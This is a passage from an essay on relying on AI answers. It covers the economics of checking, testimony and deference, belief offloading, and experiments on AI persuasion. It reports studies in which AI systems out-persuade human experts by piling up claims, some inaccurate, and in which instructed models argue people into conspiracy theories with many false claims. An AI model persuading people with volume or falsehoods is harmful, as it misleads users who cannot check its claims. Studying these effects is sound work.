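As an assistant becomes more reliable, each user has less reason to check what it produces. If *p* is 0.10, *d* is 0.5 and *L* is $100, a check is worth $5, or ten minutes to a person who values their time at $30 an hour. If the assistant improves until *p* is 0.02, the check is worth $1, or two minutes, which may not be long enough to read the source.

A more reliable assistant can leave people with more false beliefs. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches half the errors, and acting on a wrong answer costs $100. Checking is then worthwhile only when the error rate is above 4%. At an error rate of 5%, the user checks every answer and acts on wrong answers 2.5% of the time. If the error rate falls to 3.9%, she stops checking and acts on wrong answers 3.9% of the time. She is still better off, because her average cost per answer, including the time she spends checking,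 drops from $4.50 to $3.90. But someone who cares about her governing her own beliefs, and not only about her welfare, might not welcome the change.

People don't closely follow the incentives in the model. Yazan and colleagues paid a bonus of £0.10 for each correct answer. Because the chatbot was wrong half the time, even a perfect check was worth only 5p on average, which participants earned in about 14 seconds at the study's rate of pay. If only the money mattered, hardly anyone should have opened a web page, yet 82 people did so for every question. They may have cared about being right, or assumed that the researchers expected them to check. An experiment with such small stakes is weak evidence about what people do when a wrong answer could cost them their savings.

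Users also don't know *p* or *d*, and the way a system presents its answers can raise *c* where *L* is largest. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's summaries cited no sources for 17.6% of high-risk health questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones, so people asking high-risk questions more often had to find sources themselves to check the answer.

Automated checking might reverse the trend by making *c* very small. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) includes a small test of such checking. AI systems had claimed that papers they were given came close to a particular research question, and independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 errors and wrongly rejected 3 of the 12 correct claims. That puts *d* at about 0.8 on this narrow task. People might also benefit from a second AI opinion. In Yazan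 and colleagues' experiment, participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But the same person did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more, so the tools may not explain the higher accuracy.

### One check for many readers

A check is worth more when many people rely on the same artifact. If *n* readers would each lose *L* by acting on an error, and whoever finds it can warn them all, one check is worth *n* × *d* × *p* × *L*. With 1,000 readers, the check that was worth $1 to a single user is worth $1,000, enough to pay an engineer for several hours.

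Not everyone has to check. Suppose that each reader has a 1% chance of checking the file and that each check has a 50% chance of finding a given error. The chance that somebody finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)ⁿ

This comes to 0.5% for one reader, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. So a rate of checking that would be alarmingly low in a private conversation could be adequate for a widely read document.

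The formula assumes that readers notice errors independently of one another, which is optimistic. If the flood-barrier file leaves out maintenance and nobody thinks of it, a thousand readers will miss the omission as easily as one. The formula also assumes that whoever finds an error tells the other readers before they act on the file.

Someone also has to decide to check. With maintenance included, the barrier loses the town $2.0m. If there is a 2% chance of an error that large and a check would find it half the time, the check is worth $20,000 to the town. But if 10,000 households share the loss equally, the check is worth only $2 to the resident. The resident might sensibly leave it to a neighbour, who can reason the same way.

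Access to a working spreadsheet helped a graduate student find an error in a well-known economics paper. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians cited the paper in arguments for cutting public spending. In 2013 the student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce the result for a class assignment and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he found a formula that left out five countries. After correcting the formula and changing some choices about data and weighting that Reinhart and Rogoff defended, Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin calculated that those economies had grown by 2.2% a year on average.

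For three years, a large, expert readership missed the mistake in the formula because readers had the published result but not the file. The person who found it had a reason to look that was unrelated to his share of the public debt. Auditors and reviewers check because it is their job, and rivals check because they would enjoy finding a mistake. So the best person to check the resident's spreadsheet is probably a councillor who opposes the barrier.

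A private conversation offers none of this. Even if a million people ask an assistant the same question, each may get a differently worded answer, and a user who spots a mistake corrects it only in their own chat. Personalisation makes this worse, because an answer tailored to one person's circumstances may contain errors that nobody else could find. Publishing an artifact is a way to get other people to check it, which is a better argument for the norm than the hope that each user will check what they are given.

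AI answers may also draw readers away from texts that people already check together. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan that Google's summaries reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. A reader who finds a mistake in a Wikipedia article can usually correct it for the next reader, but can't do the same for a summary. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues, as a concern about the future, that human review of AI-produced knowledge could lapse altogether. It calls for such systems to be open to falsification and to have technical records of provenance. None of the studies above followed an AI-made document through many readers, so the benefit of shared checking for such documents is also a conjecture.

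### Belief offloading

The studies of clicks and citations record what people do with an answer, but not what happens to their beliefs afterwards. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* gives three conditions for a person to have offloaded a belief onto an AI system. The person holds the belief because of the system's output, goes on to reason from it or act on it, and keeps doing so over time and in other settings. The paper first presents all three as necessary but later says the first two may be enough, so what counts as offloading is vague.

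The paper also distinguishes assisted from automated offloading. In the assisted form, the system supplies reasons and comparisons, and the user questions and refines them before settling on a belief. In the automated form, the system supplies a conclusion and the user accepts it at face value. The resident's offloading would be assisted if she asked about discount rates and upkeep before making up her mind, and automated if she just accepted the answer. The paper predicts that the automated form will produce beliefs that people keep without scrutiny, because they had little chance to challenge them at the start.

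This is plausible, but people can discuss an answer with the system without checking it. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more asked the chatbot more follow-up questions and visited fewer outside pages. They participated in the way assisted offloading requires, but relied more on a single source.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that users can skip the work of comparing documents and deciding which to believe when a language model gives them one fluent answer, whereas a search engine leaves that work to them. The paper calls the resulting condition "epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having judged it.

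They argue in part that language models only continue patterns in text, and that larger models become more convincing without knowing more. That is hard to reconcile with the computer-checked proofs that models produced in 2026. But the claim about users doesn't depend on this argument. People can just as easily skip judging for themselves when the system is right, and they have more reason to.

Another part of the experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest to testing this claim. Half the participants used a "warm" chatbot, which gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" These participants were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, although they checked outside sources about as often as the others. The style had no significant effect on accuracy, so this is modest evidence that people can be persuaded partly by a chatbot's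 manner when they should be persuaded by its reasons.

Experiments support the first condition for belief offloading best. Yazan and colleagues randomised which answers were wrong, and participants did much better on the questions where the chatbot was right, so their choices depended partly on its answers. The second condition has only weak support, since choosing an option in a paid quiz is a minimal form of action. The third is conjecture, as is the idea that one offloaded belief leads to others. The paper on belief offloading treats the size and direction of these effects as open questions, and the experiments described here took people about 20 minutes.

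To test the third condition, researchers would have to come back weeks later, tell participants which answers had been wrong, and see whether they also gave up the conclusions they had since drawn from those answers. The resident might accept at once that the barrier will lose money but still think the councillors who voted against it are bad with figures.

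## Believing something because an AI says so

A resident who accepts an answer about the barrier without checking it is doing what people do with most of what they know. Few people have examined the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer or measured the distance to the sun. They rely on testimony, which means they take someone else's word for it. Gelfert (2018) reports in *Testimony* that most philosophers accept testimony as an important source of knowledge and argue mainly about how and when it works.

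The strict version of the norm allows AI systems to influence beliefs only through inspectable artifacts, so it would forbid them from giving testimony at all. Its defenders have to explain why people may believe something because another person says so, but not because an AI system does.

### The argument from dependence

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the classic defence of relying on others. Suppose person A has evidence for a claim. Person B has none, but has good reason to believe that A did the research needed to get that evidence. Hardwig argues that B then has good reason to believe the claim too, even if B could never have done or understood the research.

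B's reason is unusual because it isn't evidence for the claim itself. The case that smoking causes cancer does not get stronger each time another smoker hears that doctors have made it. A chain of people who rely on each other must end with someone who has the evidence. But if beliefs like B's were irrational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society discovered more, because each person could master a smaller share of what was known. Hardwig finds that conclusion paradoxical.

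Scientists depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind it wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or no single physicist knows the result and only the team does.

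Most footnotes, Hardwig adds, are appeals to authority, and so is the source beside the $3m in the resident's spreadsheet.

Hardwig goes further and argues that a layperson who recognises someone as an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer to them. The layperson can raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether those objections are any good. The exceptions are doubts about the expert's honesty or interests, as when a patient suspects that a doctor is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for a colleague. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other doctors, who can test the argument whatever the motive behind it.

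The argument extends to AI only if something fills A's role. If the system ran the calculation on the town's own figures, and the resident has good reason to think so, she is in roughly B's position. If it instead produced a plausible sentence from what people generally write about flood barriers, nobody she is relying on has researched this barrier and her deference has no basis, though she couldn't tell this from a bare "yes".

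### Three theories of testimony

Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer needs to know about a speaker to be justified in believing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that other sources, such as perception, memory and induction, must justify our trust in what people tell us. *The Epistemology of Testimony* states the strongest form of this view, that anyone who justifiably believes something on another person's word can give sufficient grounds for it that are not themselves testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists the main considerations on each side. Reductionists point out that speakers can deceive and that a hearer who demands no grounds seems gullible. Their opponents argue that most people have checked too little testimony to generalise from, and that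 young children learn from what adults tell them long before they could defend doing so.

Reductionism raises no special problem for trusting machines. A speaker without intentions can still have a track record, and researchers can test a chatbot on thousands of questions, more than most human advisers would agree to answer. But the resident mostly learns about those tests by reading about them, so she is relying on testimony again. Her first-hand evidence is limited to the answers she has been able to check, perhaps about recipes and train times, and these may be weak evidence of the chatbot's accuracy on flood engineering.

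Non-reductionists treat testimony, like memory, as a basic source of justification, so a hearer may accept what someone says unless there is a reason to doubt it. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat chatbots this way in ordinary conversation. People argue with chatbots, get frustrated by evasive answers, and cite chatbots to others. Developers encourage this by building systems that speak in the first person, apologise and correct themselves. The paper acknowledges that researchers and some professionals treat the output as data to verify.

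Even if this describes what users do, it doesn't show that they are entitled to do it. In a well-known argument for default trust, the philosopher Tyler Burge says that an intelligible statement is itself a sign of a rational source. But the dispute is about whether fluent text from a language model is such a sign. Someone could reply that the models have earned default trust by being right so often, but then their track record justifies the trust, and a reductionist would agree. Anyone who knows how often cited pages fail to support AI answers already has a reason for doubt.

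On the assurance view, which Richard Moran and others defend, telling someone something is different from leaving evidence for them to find. A footprint is evidence that someone passed by, but a neighbour who says "I walked past at noon" also takes responsibility for the claim, and the hearer can complain if it is false. An AI system's answer could be excellent evidence and still give the user no assurance, because it isn't clear that anyone has taken responsibility for it.

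### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) turn this worry into an argument that machines cannot testify at all. They start from Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action in which speakers commit themselves to defending the claim with reasons and to acting as if it were true. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit a speaker to, and so can't really mean them.

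Most writers on AI ethics agree that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. If assertion requires responsibility, machines can't assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it. People rarely notice this because a manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for the machine before they encounter it. Even then, if the output proves false, the person who vouched can only answer that the machine said so, which is an excuse and not a justification. Sparrow and Flenady say this gap can only be "plastered over". A community can agree on who may vouch for which machines, for instance after a trusted expert has watched one perform reliably for years, but it may later have to withdraw that permission.

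"Evidentially worthless" is too strong, as another of Brandom's examples shows. A parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things hasn't claimed anything, but Brandom grants that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Likewise, if a resident has seen the system get similar sums right, its answer is evidence for her, no matter who vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady accept that she may form a belief on this basis, and add that she is then responsible for it.

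They also hold that AI outputs have no conceptual content, partly because ChatGPT can connect the word "red" to other words but can't stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so this reason depends on the particular machine. The point about accountability applies whatever the machine, and it matters most when someone passes a belief on to others. Suppose the resident tells the council that the barrier will pay for itself, and a councillor asks how she knows. She can't defend the claim she has vouched for, because she didn't do the calculation and the company behind the system has probably warned its users that the system makes mistakes.

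A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), makes a more practical case. People stake their reputation on what they assert, and listeners keep track of who has been right about what, cross-examine speakers and trace claims to their origin. In the post's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has one source, not two. Similarly, two members of the town council who separately say that the barrier will pay for itself seem to support the claim independently, but they may both have asked the same chatbot.

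The post adds that even if language models turned out to be minds, their text would still not be the testimony of the person who shares it. One commenter replied with a story about a live role-playing game in which the players, speaking as fictional characters with no reputations of their own, worked together to solve a real logic puzzle. Reasoning can evidently be sound when nobody vouches for it, though a listener who doubts the solution has no one to hold accountable for it.

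### Replies in favour of AI testimony

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces the exclusion of machines from testimony to three requirements. Philosophers hold that a testifier must intend to tell, must be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust and not merely rely on. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by noting that trust can be betrayed. For example, a shelf that collapses may disappoint its owner, but it hasn't betrayed them.

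Freiman agrees that machines fail all three conditions, but doubts that testimony always needs the first. Readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, although she did not directly intend to tell them anything. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but holds that a passenger who discovers that no one is speaking has no less reason to believe the train times. This counts against the view that a hearer can't be justified without a speaker.

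Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state or clearly imply a proposition. An AI must have generated it, with no other person directly involved. And receiving it must feel to some degree like hearing from a human. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction and a phone that reads out a brother's text message both fail the second condition. A virtual assistant would qualify if it looked up the current number of vaccine doses and reported it. Responsibility falls on the people and institutions behind the system, though Freiman leaves open how to divide it among them.

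The third condition is the weakest, because a warmer voice would make the assistant's output a clearer case of AI-testimony without making it more likely to be true. People agree more with a wrong chatbot when it is friendly. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, Weng Hong (2026) also defends AI testimony but argues that an in-between category is unnecessary.

It may be more useful to ask when it is reasonable to rely on what an AI says, whatever we call that reliance. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) addresses this question without attributing beliefs or intentions to language models. It borrows two conditions from work on human testimony: competence, and responsiveness to the situation and needs of the people who depend on the source. It also draws on Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who must be right and show some detectable sign of being right, so that the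 inquirer can tell when to rely on them. A source that is right on average may give no sign of when a question is beyond its competence. An answer that ended "these figures leave out maintenance" would give the resident such a sign.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski argues that someone who has found a reliable authority should set their own opinion aside. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her principle of preemption, on which the authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons" instead of adding to them. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite. People keep some control, because something becomes an authority for them through their own conscientious judgment that believing it will leave them with beliefs that survive their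 later reflection.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the same principle for AI systems that outperform their users, and explains its appeal with a "track-record" argument. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, the resident manages 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

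system right, resident wrong: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285

resident right, system wrong: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035

When they disagree, the system is therefore right 0.285 ÷ 0.320, or 89%, of the time. If she always overrode it in those cases, she would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for AI. Users may assume that a system with such a good record has already considered whatever they know. If the system gives no reasons, a user who discards their own has none left. Lange also objects that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. That may be true of a program that classifies X-rays, but chatbots often express both.

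Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which users weigh an AI's output together with their other reasons. In practice, this means deferring by default to a system with an established advantage. Users should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have reasons the system plausibly did not consider.

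In the example above, the system's record gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of its answer, and the resident's contrary hunch gives odds of 7 to 3 against it. Combining these reasons means multiplying the odds, not splitting the difference. The result is about 8 to 1 in favour, so she should still believe the system. The two views differ on what she should believe only when she has a much better reason than a hunch.

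Suppose she works in the town's accounts office. The system tells her that the barrier will pay for itself, but she has just seen a maintenance contract for $0.8m a year, signed yesterday and not yet public. Under the preemption principle, the system's answer replaces her other reasons, including the contract, so she should believe that the barrier will pay for itself. Under the total evidence view, she should also count the contract, which turns the gain of $11.9m into a loss of $2.0m. If she thinks such a contract is 100 times more likely to exist when a barrier will lose money than when it will pay for itself, combining this with the system's answer gives odds of 100 to 19 that it will lose money, a probability of 84%. Lange would have her show the system the contract and ask again, or weigh the contract against the system's answer herself.

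A defender of preemption could reply that the resident should stop treating the system as an authority on a question where it lacks a vital fact. Zagzebski allows something similar when a sensible doctor suddenly tells a patient to take thousands of pills a day. But the resident can see that the fact is vital only by thinking about the barrier's costs, which is the reasoning that preemption requires her to put aside. Jennifer Lackey's *To preempt or not to preempt* (2016) concludes that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace them. Lange's rule is a mixture, since the user defers outside the four exceptions.

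The resident has little use for a spreadsheet if preemption is right, because she shouldn't be weighing its contents. But if the total evidence view is right, she needs to know what the system took into account so she can tell whether it had already considered the contract. She can't learn this from a "yes" alone, but she could from one extra sentence listing the costs the system had counted.

### Two views of autonomy

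Kant told people to think for themselves, and many philosophers still regard this as central to governing one's own beliefs. Levy (2023) surveys their reasons in *Against Intellectual Autonomy* before disagreeing. Some appeal to dignity, which a mind shaped by others would seem to lack. Alessandra Tanesini argues that only people who govern their own beliefs can answer for them, so only they can serve as informants and not merely as sources of information. Matheson points to the practical benefit that someone who has worked through a question is better able to answer new objections, whereas someone who took another person's word doesn't know whether that person had considered them. For example, a resident who had built the spreadsheet herself would know at once whether it included maintenance.

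Independent thinking can also help a group. Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the barrier will pay for itself, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of one AI system that is right 90% of the time, each resident becomes more accurate, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes. Real residents read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their mistakes already overlap and the true loss would be smaller.

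Levy thinks "intellectual autonomy" is the wrong name for what these philosophers value. He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down" and then explain that it mostly consists of listening respectfully. He says philosophers on Earth do much the same when they praise autonomy and then explain that it requires a lot of deference. He also thinks the name does harm, because it makes calls to "do your own research" seem more respectable. Levy prefers "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from Heather Battaly. People need others even to know when to have no opinion. For example, a layperson can learn only from experts that nobody can yet say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe.

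When deciding what to believe, interdependent thinkers look for signs of competence, agreement among sources and evidence that the speaker shares their values. Levy concedes that independent thinkers might make a group more reliable, but answers that institutions such as peer review, which are themselves a way of thinking with others, can supply useful dissent.

Levy's filters work less well on chatbots. A chatbot writes fluently about almost any subject, so its fluency is a poor sign of competence. Two chatbots may agree only because their developers trained them on similar text. On Levy's account, then, users may in principle defer to AI a good deal, but they have too few of the cues they would need to do so intelligently.

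Carter and Levy (2026), in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, extend the argument to technology. They hold that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on tools as well as other people, because people manage their beliefs and attention through collaboration, trust and institutions. On this view, a resident hasn't lost anything just by relying on an AI system. The research project behind the book, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, also asks when such support stops helping people to think and becomes paternalistic. The view doesn't imply that every way of acquiring a belief is acceptable, and Carter has argued elsewhere that a belief that scientists brainwash into someone is not knowledge.

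Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They list four typical features: figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own competences, and believing conscientiously. In their example, Agnes uses Grammarly, a program that suggests corrections to a person's writing. Her autonomy is minimal when she uses it at age nine, but remains high when she uses it years later as a professional editor, because by then she has the competence to judge its suggestions. They also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people think they are still competent while becoming dependent on the tool.

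The Grammarly case counts against judging a system by its output alone. Both Agneses can accept or reject each correction, but only the editor can tell a good one from a bad one. An engineer and the resident would differ in the same way over the flood-barrier file. But the graded account doesn't settle how to weigh one feature against another. A resident who trusts a well-tested system for good reasons scores low on figuring things out and high on reasonable trust, and people who value different kinds of autonomy will disagree about whether she has enough.

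### Which versions of the norm survive

The argument from dependence defeats the strict version, which forbids people to learn from an AI system's word even when they have good grounds for trusting it, yet permits artifacts that themselves rest on testimony. The testimony gap doesn't justify the strict version. If the problem with a bare answer is that no one will take responsibility for it, a spreadsheet that no one will take responsibility for has the same problem.

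The minimal version is defensible, because trusting a source for good reasons doesn't bypass anyone's judgment. But it allows answers that contain too little. An honest "yes" would be enough, even if the resident couldn't tell whether the system did the sum or whether her contract would change the result. By the standards of both Craig's good informant and Lange's fourth exception, the answer should also include a short statement of what it is based on and what it leaves out.

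The default version is also still defensible. Its main weakness is that "consequential" is vague, and the argument helps clarify the term. One sign that a claim is consequential is that the user will have to justify it to someone else. For example, a resident who writes to the council that the barrier will pay for itself is vouching for that claim, and she needs something to show a councillor who asks how she knows. If she has asked the system to draft the letter, it can foresee that need.

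## Persuasion by open argument

The minimal version of the norm lets an AI system argue with people for any length of time, provided it persuades them with reasons. This seems safe because people can examine a reason offered openly and reject it if it is bad. If people reliably rejected bad reasons, true conclusions would be easier to argue for than false ones, and a developer who wanted a persuasive system would have to build an accurate one.

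Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo respond to the evidence they found convincing. The conversations reduced their belief by about 20%, an encouraging early result. But the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so the experiment couldn't show whether an equally fluent argument for one would have worked as well.

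### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

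The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side (points) |
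|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The coaching gave debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

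The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6p over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3p.

All of this took place in writing between strangers. A canvasser on the doorstep, or a doctor whose patients already trust them, might do better against an AI. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, nor could they detect any effect on new donations. But people return to the same assistant many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound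 the effect.

### Why the AI won

When the researchers held the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. Before that, debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words and replied in under a second.

The restriction also cut the AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

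*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, reached a similar conclusion. Its 19 language models argued with 76,977 people about 707 political issues, following different instructions, some based on theories of persuasion such as storytelling or appeals to the listener's own moral values. The most effective instruction was simply to supply facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

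The systems persuaded people with information, which seems encouraging for open argument, but some of that information was inaccurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining everything that made models persuasive would make 22 checkable claims in a conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. The average system in the study made between five and six, 16% of them inaccurate.

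The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model told to produce many facts runs short of good ones. The trade-off may not be permanent, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

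Listeners, however, could hardly tell inaccurate claims from accurate ones. In 2026, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims contributed as much as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker, so they were assessing what they heard, and their assessments probably affected what they came to believe. This does not show that the AI bypassed anyone's reasoning. More claims may also persuade more for legitimate reasons. Each may add a little evidence, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. The researchers raise a third possibility, that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and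 only this comes close to bypassing reasoning. The minimal version of the norm would therefore permit most of this persuasion, even though the listeners' assessments barely depended on whether the claims were true.

### More claims than anyone can check

Suppose the system argues with the resident about the flood barrier at the pace of these experiments. It makes 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, and she has to read and reply in that time too. If 19% of the claims are inaccurate, as in the 2025 project, about seven of them are wrong. Suppose she has time to check two, picks them at random, and never makes a mistake when checking. Her chance of finding at least one of the seven is

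1 − (30/37 × 29/36) ≈ 35%

Even if both of the claims she picks are wrong, five more remain that she hasn't noticed.

The user doesn't have to check claims as fast as the system makes them. In the experiments, a conversation ended if either side was inactive for four minutes, which discouraged people from leaving to read a source, but with an ordinary assistant she can reply a week later. She is then limited by her own patience, because at two minutes a claim she would need 75 minutes to check a 15-minute conversation.

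Checking 37 claims in full takes as long in a document as in a conversation, but a document can show which claims matter. In her spreadsheet, the result depends heavily on one figure, the $3m of damage avoided each year, so she knows to check that first. In a conversation, dozens of claims may each lend the conclusion a little support, so if she refutes one, the system can concede it and still rely on the other 36.

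People might instead learn from experience which systems deserve trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this by having people discuss five reasoning questions in a row with an AI that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. When they got no feedback, the inaccurate AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, so they did not learn to distrust the inaccurate AI. Users usually get no feedback either, as with the resident and the barrier.

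### Arguing back

Examining a reason often means arguing with it, and people seem to do less of this with a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Researchers told some of them that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's view. People who believed they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and were more persuaded.

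Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying to change a machine's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less open to persuasion, and many described its position as hard-coded. Arguing back makes people think up reasons for their original opinion, which strengthens it, so people who merely listen are easier to persuade. Consistent with this explanation, the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that it could be persuaded, and also when they gave people the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people received only a single message, because then nobody could argue back with either kind of partner.

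Conspiracy theories seem to be different. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an experiment in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI. Perhaps counterarguing matters more for questions of taste, where everyone has their own reasons, than for questions of fact, such as what brought down a building. If so, the resident is more exposed when the system argues that the town should want a barrier than when it argues about the cost.

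One remedy would be to tell users that the system is open to persuasion, but only if it is. According to an article from MIT Sloan, when employees of Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's recommendation for a business case, it defended its original answer harder the more they challenged it. People who expect an AI not to change its answer are sometimes right, but that is a better reason to look elsewhere for an answer than to stop objecting.

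### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison missing from the 2024 experiment. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. At the end, the researchers told participants if the AI had deceived them and gave them a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims.

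| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without most safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

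GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one, with or without its usual safeguards. Participants rated the misleading version's arguments as stronger, found it more informative and less adversarial, and, in the first experiment, gained more trust in AI after talking to it. They may have preferred it partly because they had picked theories they found somewhat plausible, so an AI that argued against one was also disagreeing with them.

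Arguing for the truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by no more than nine points with any model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious about sharing something that could turn out to be false, since it could damage their reputation. A resident who has to defend her figures to the council would have a similar reason to be careful.

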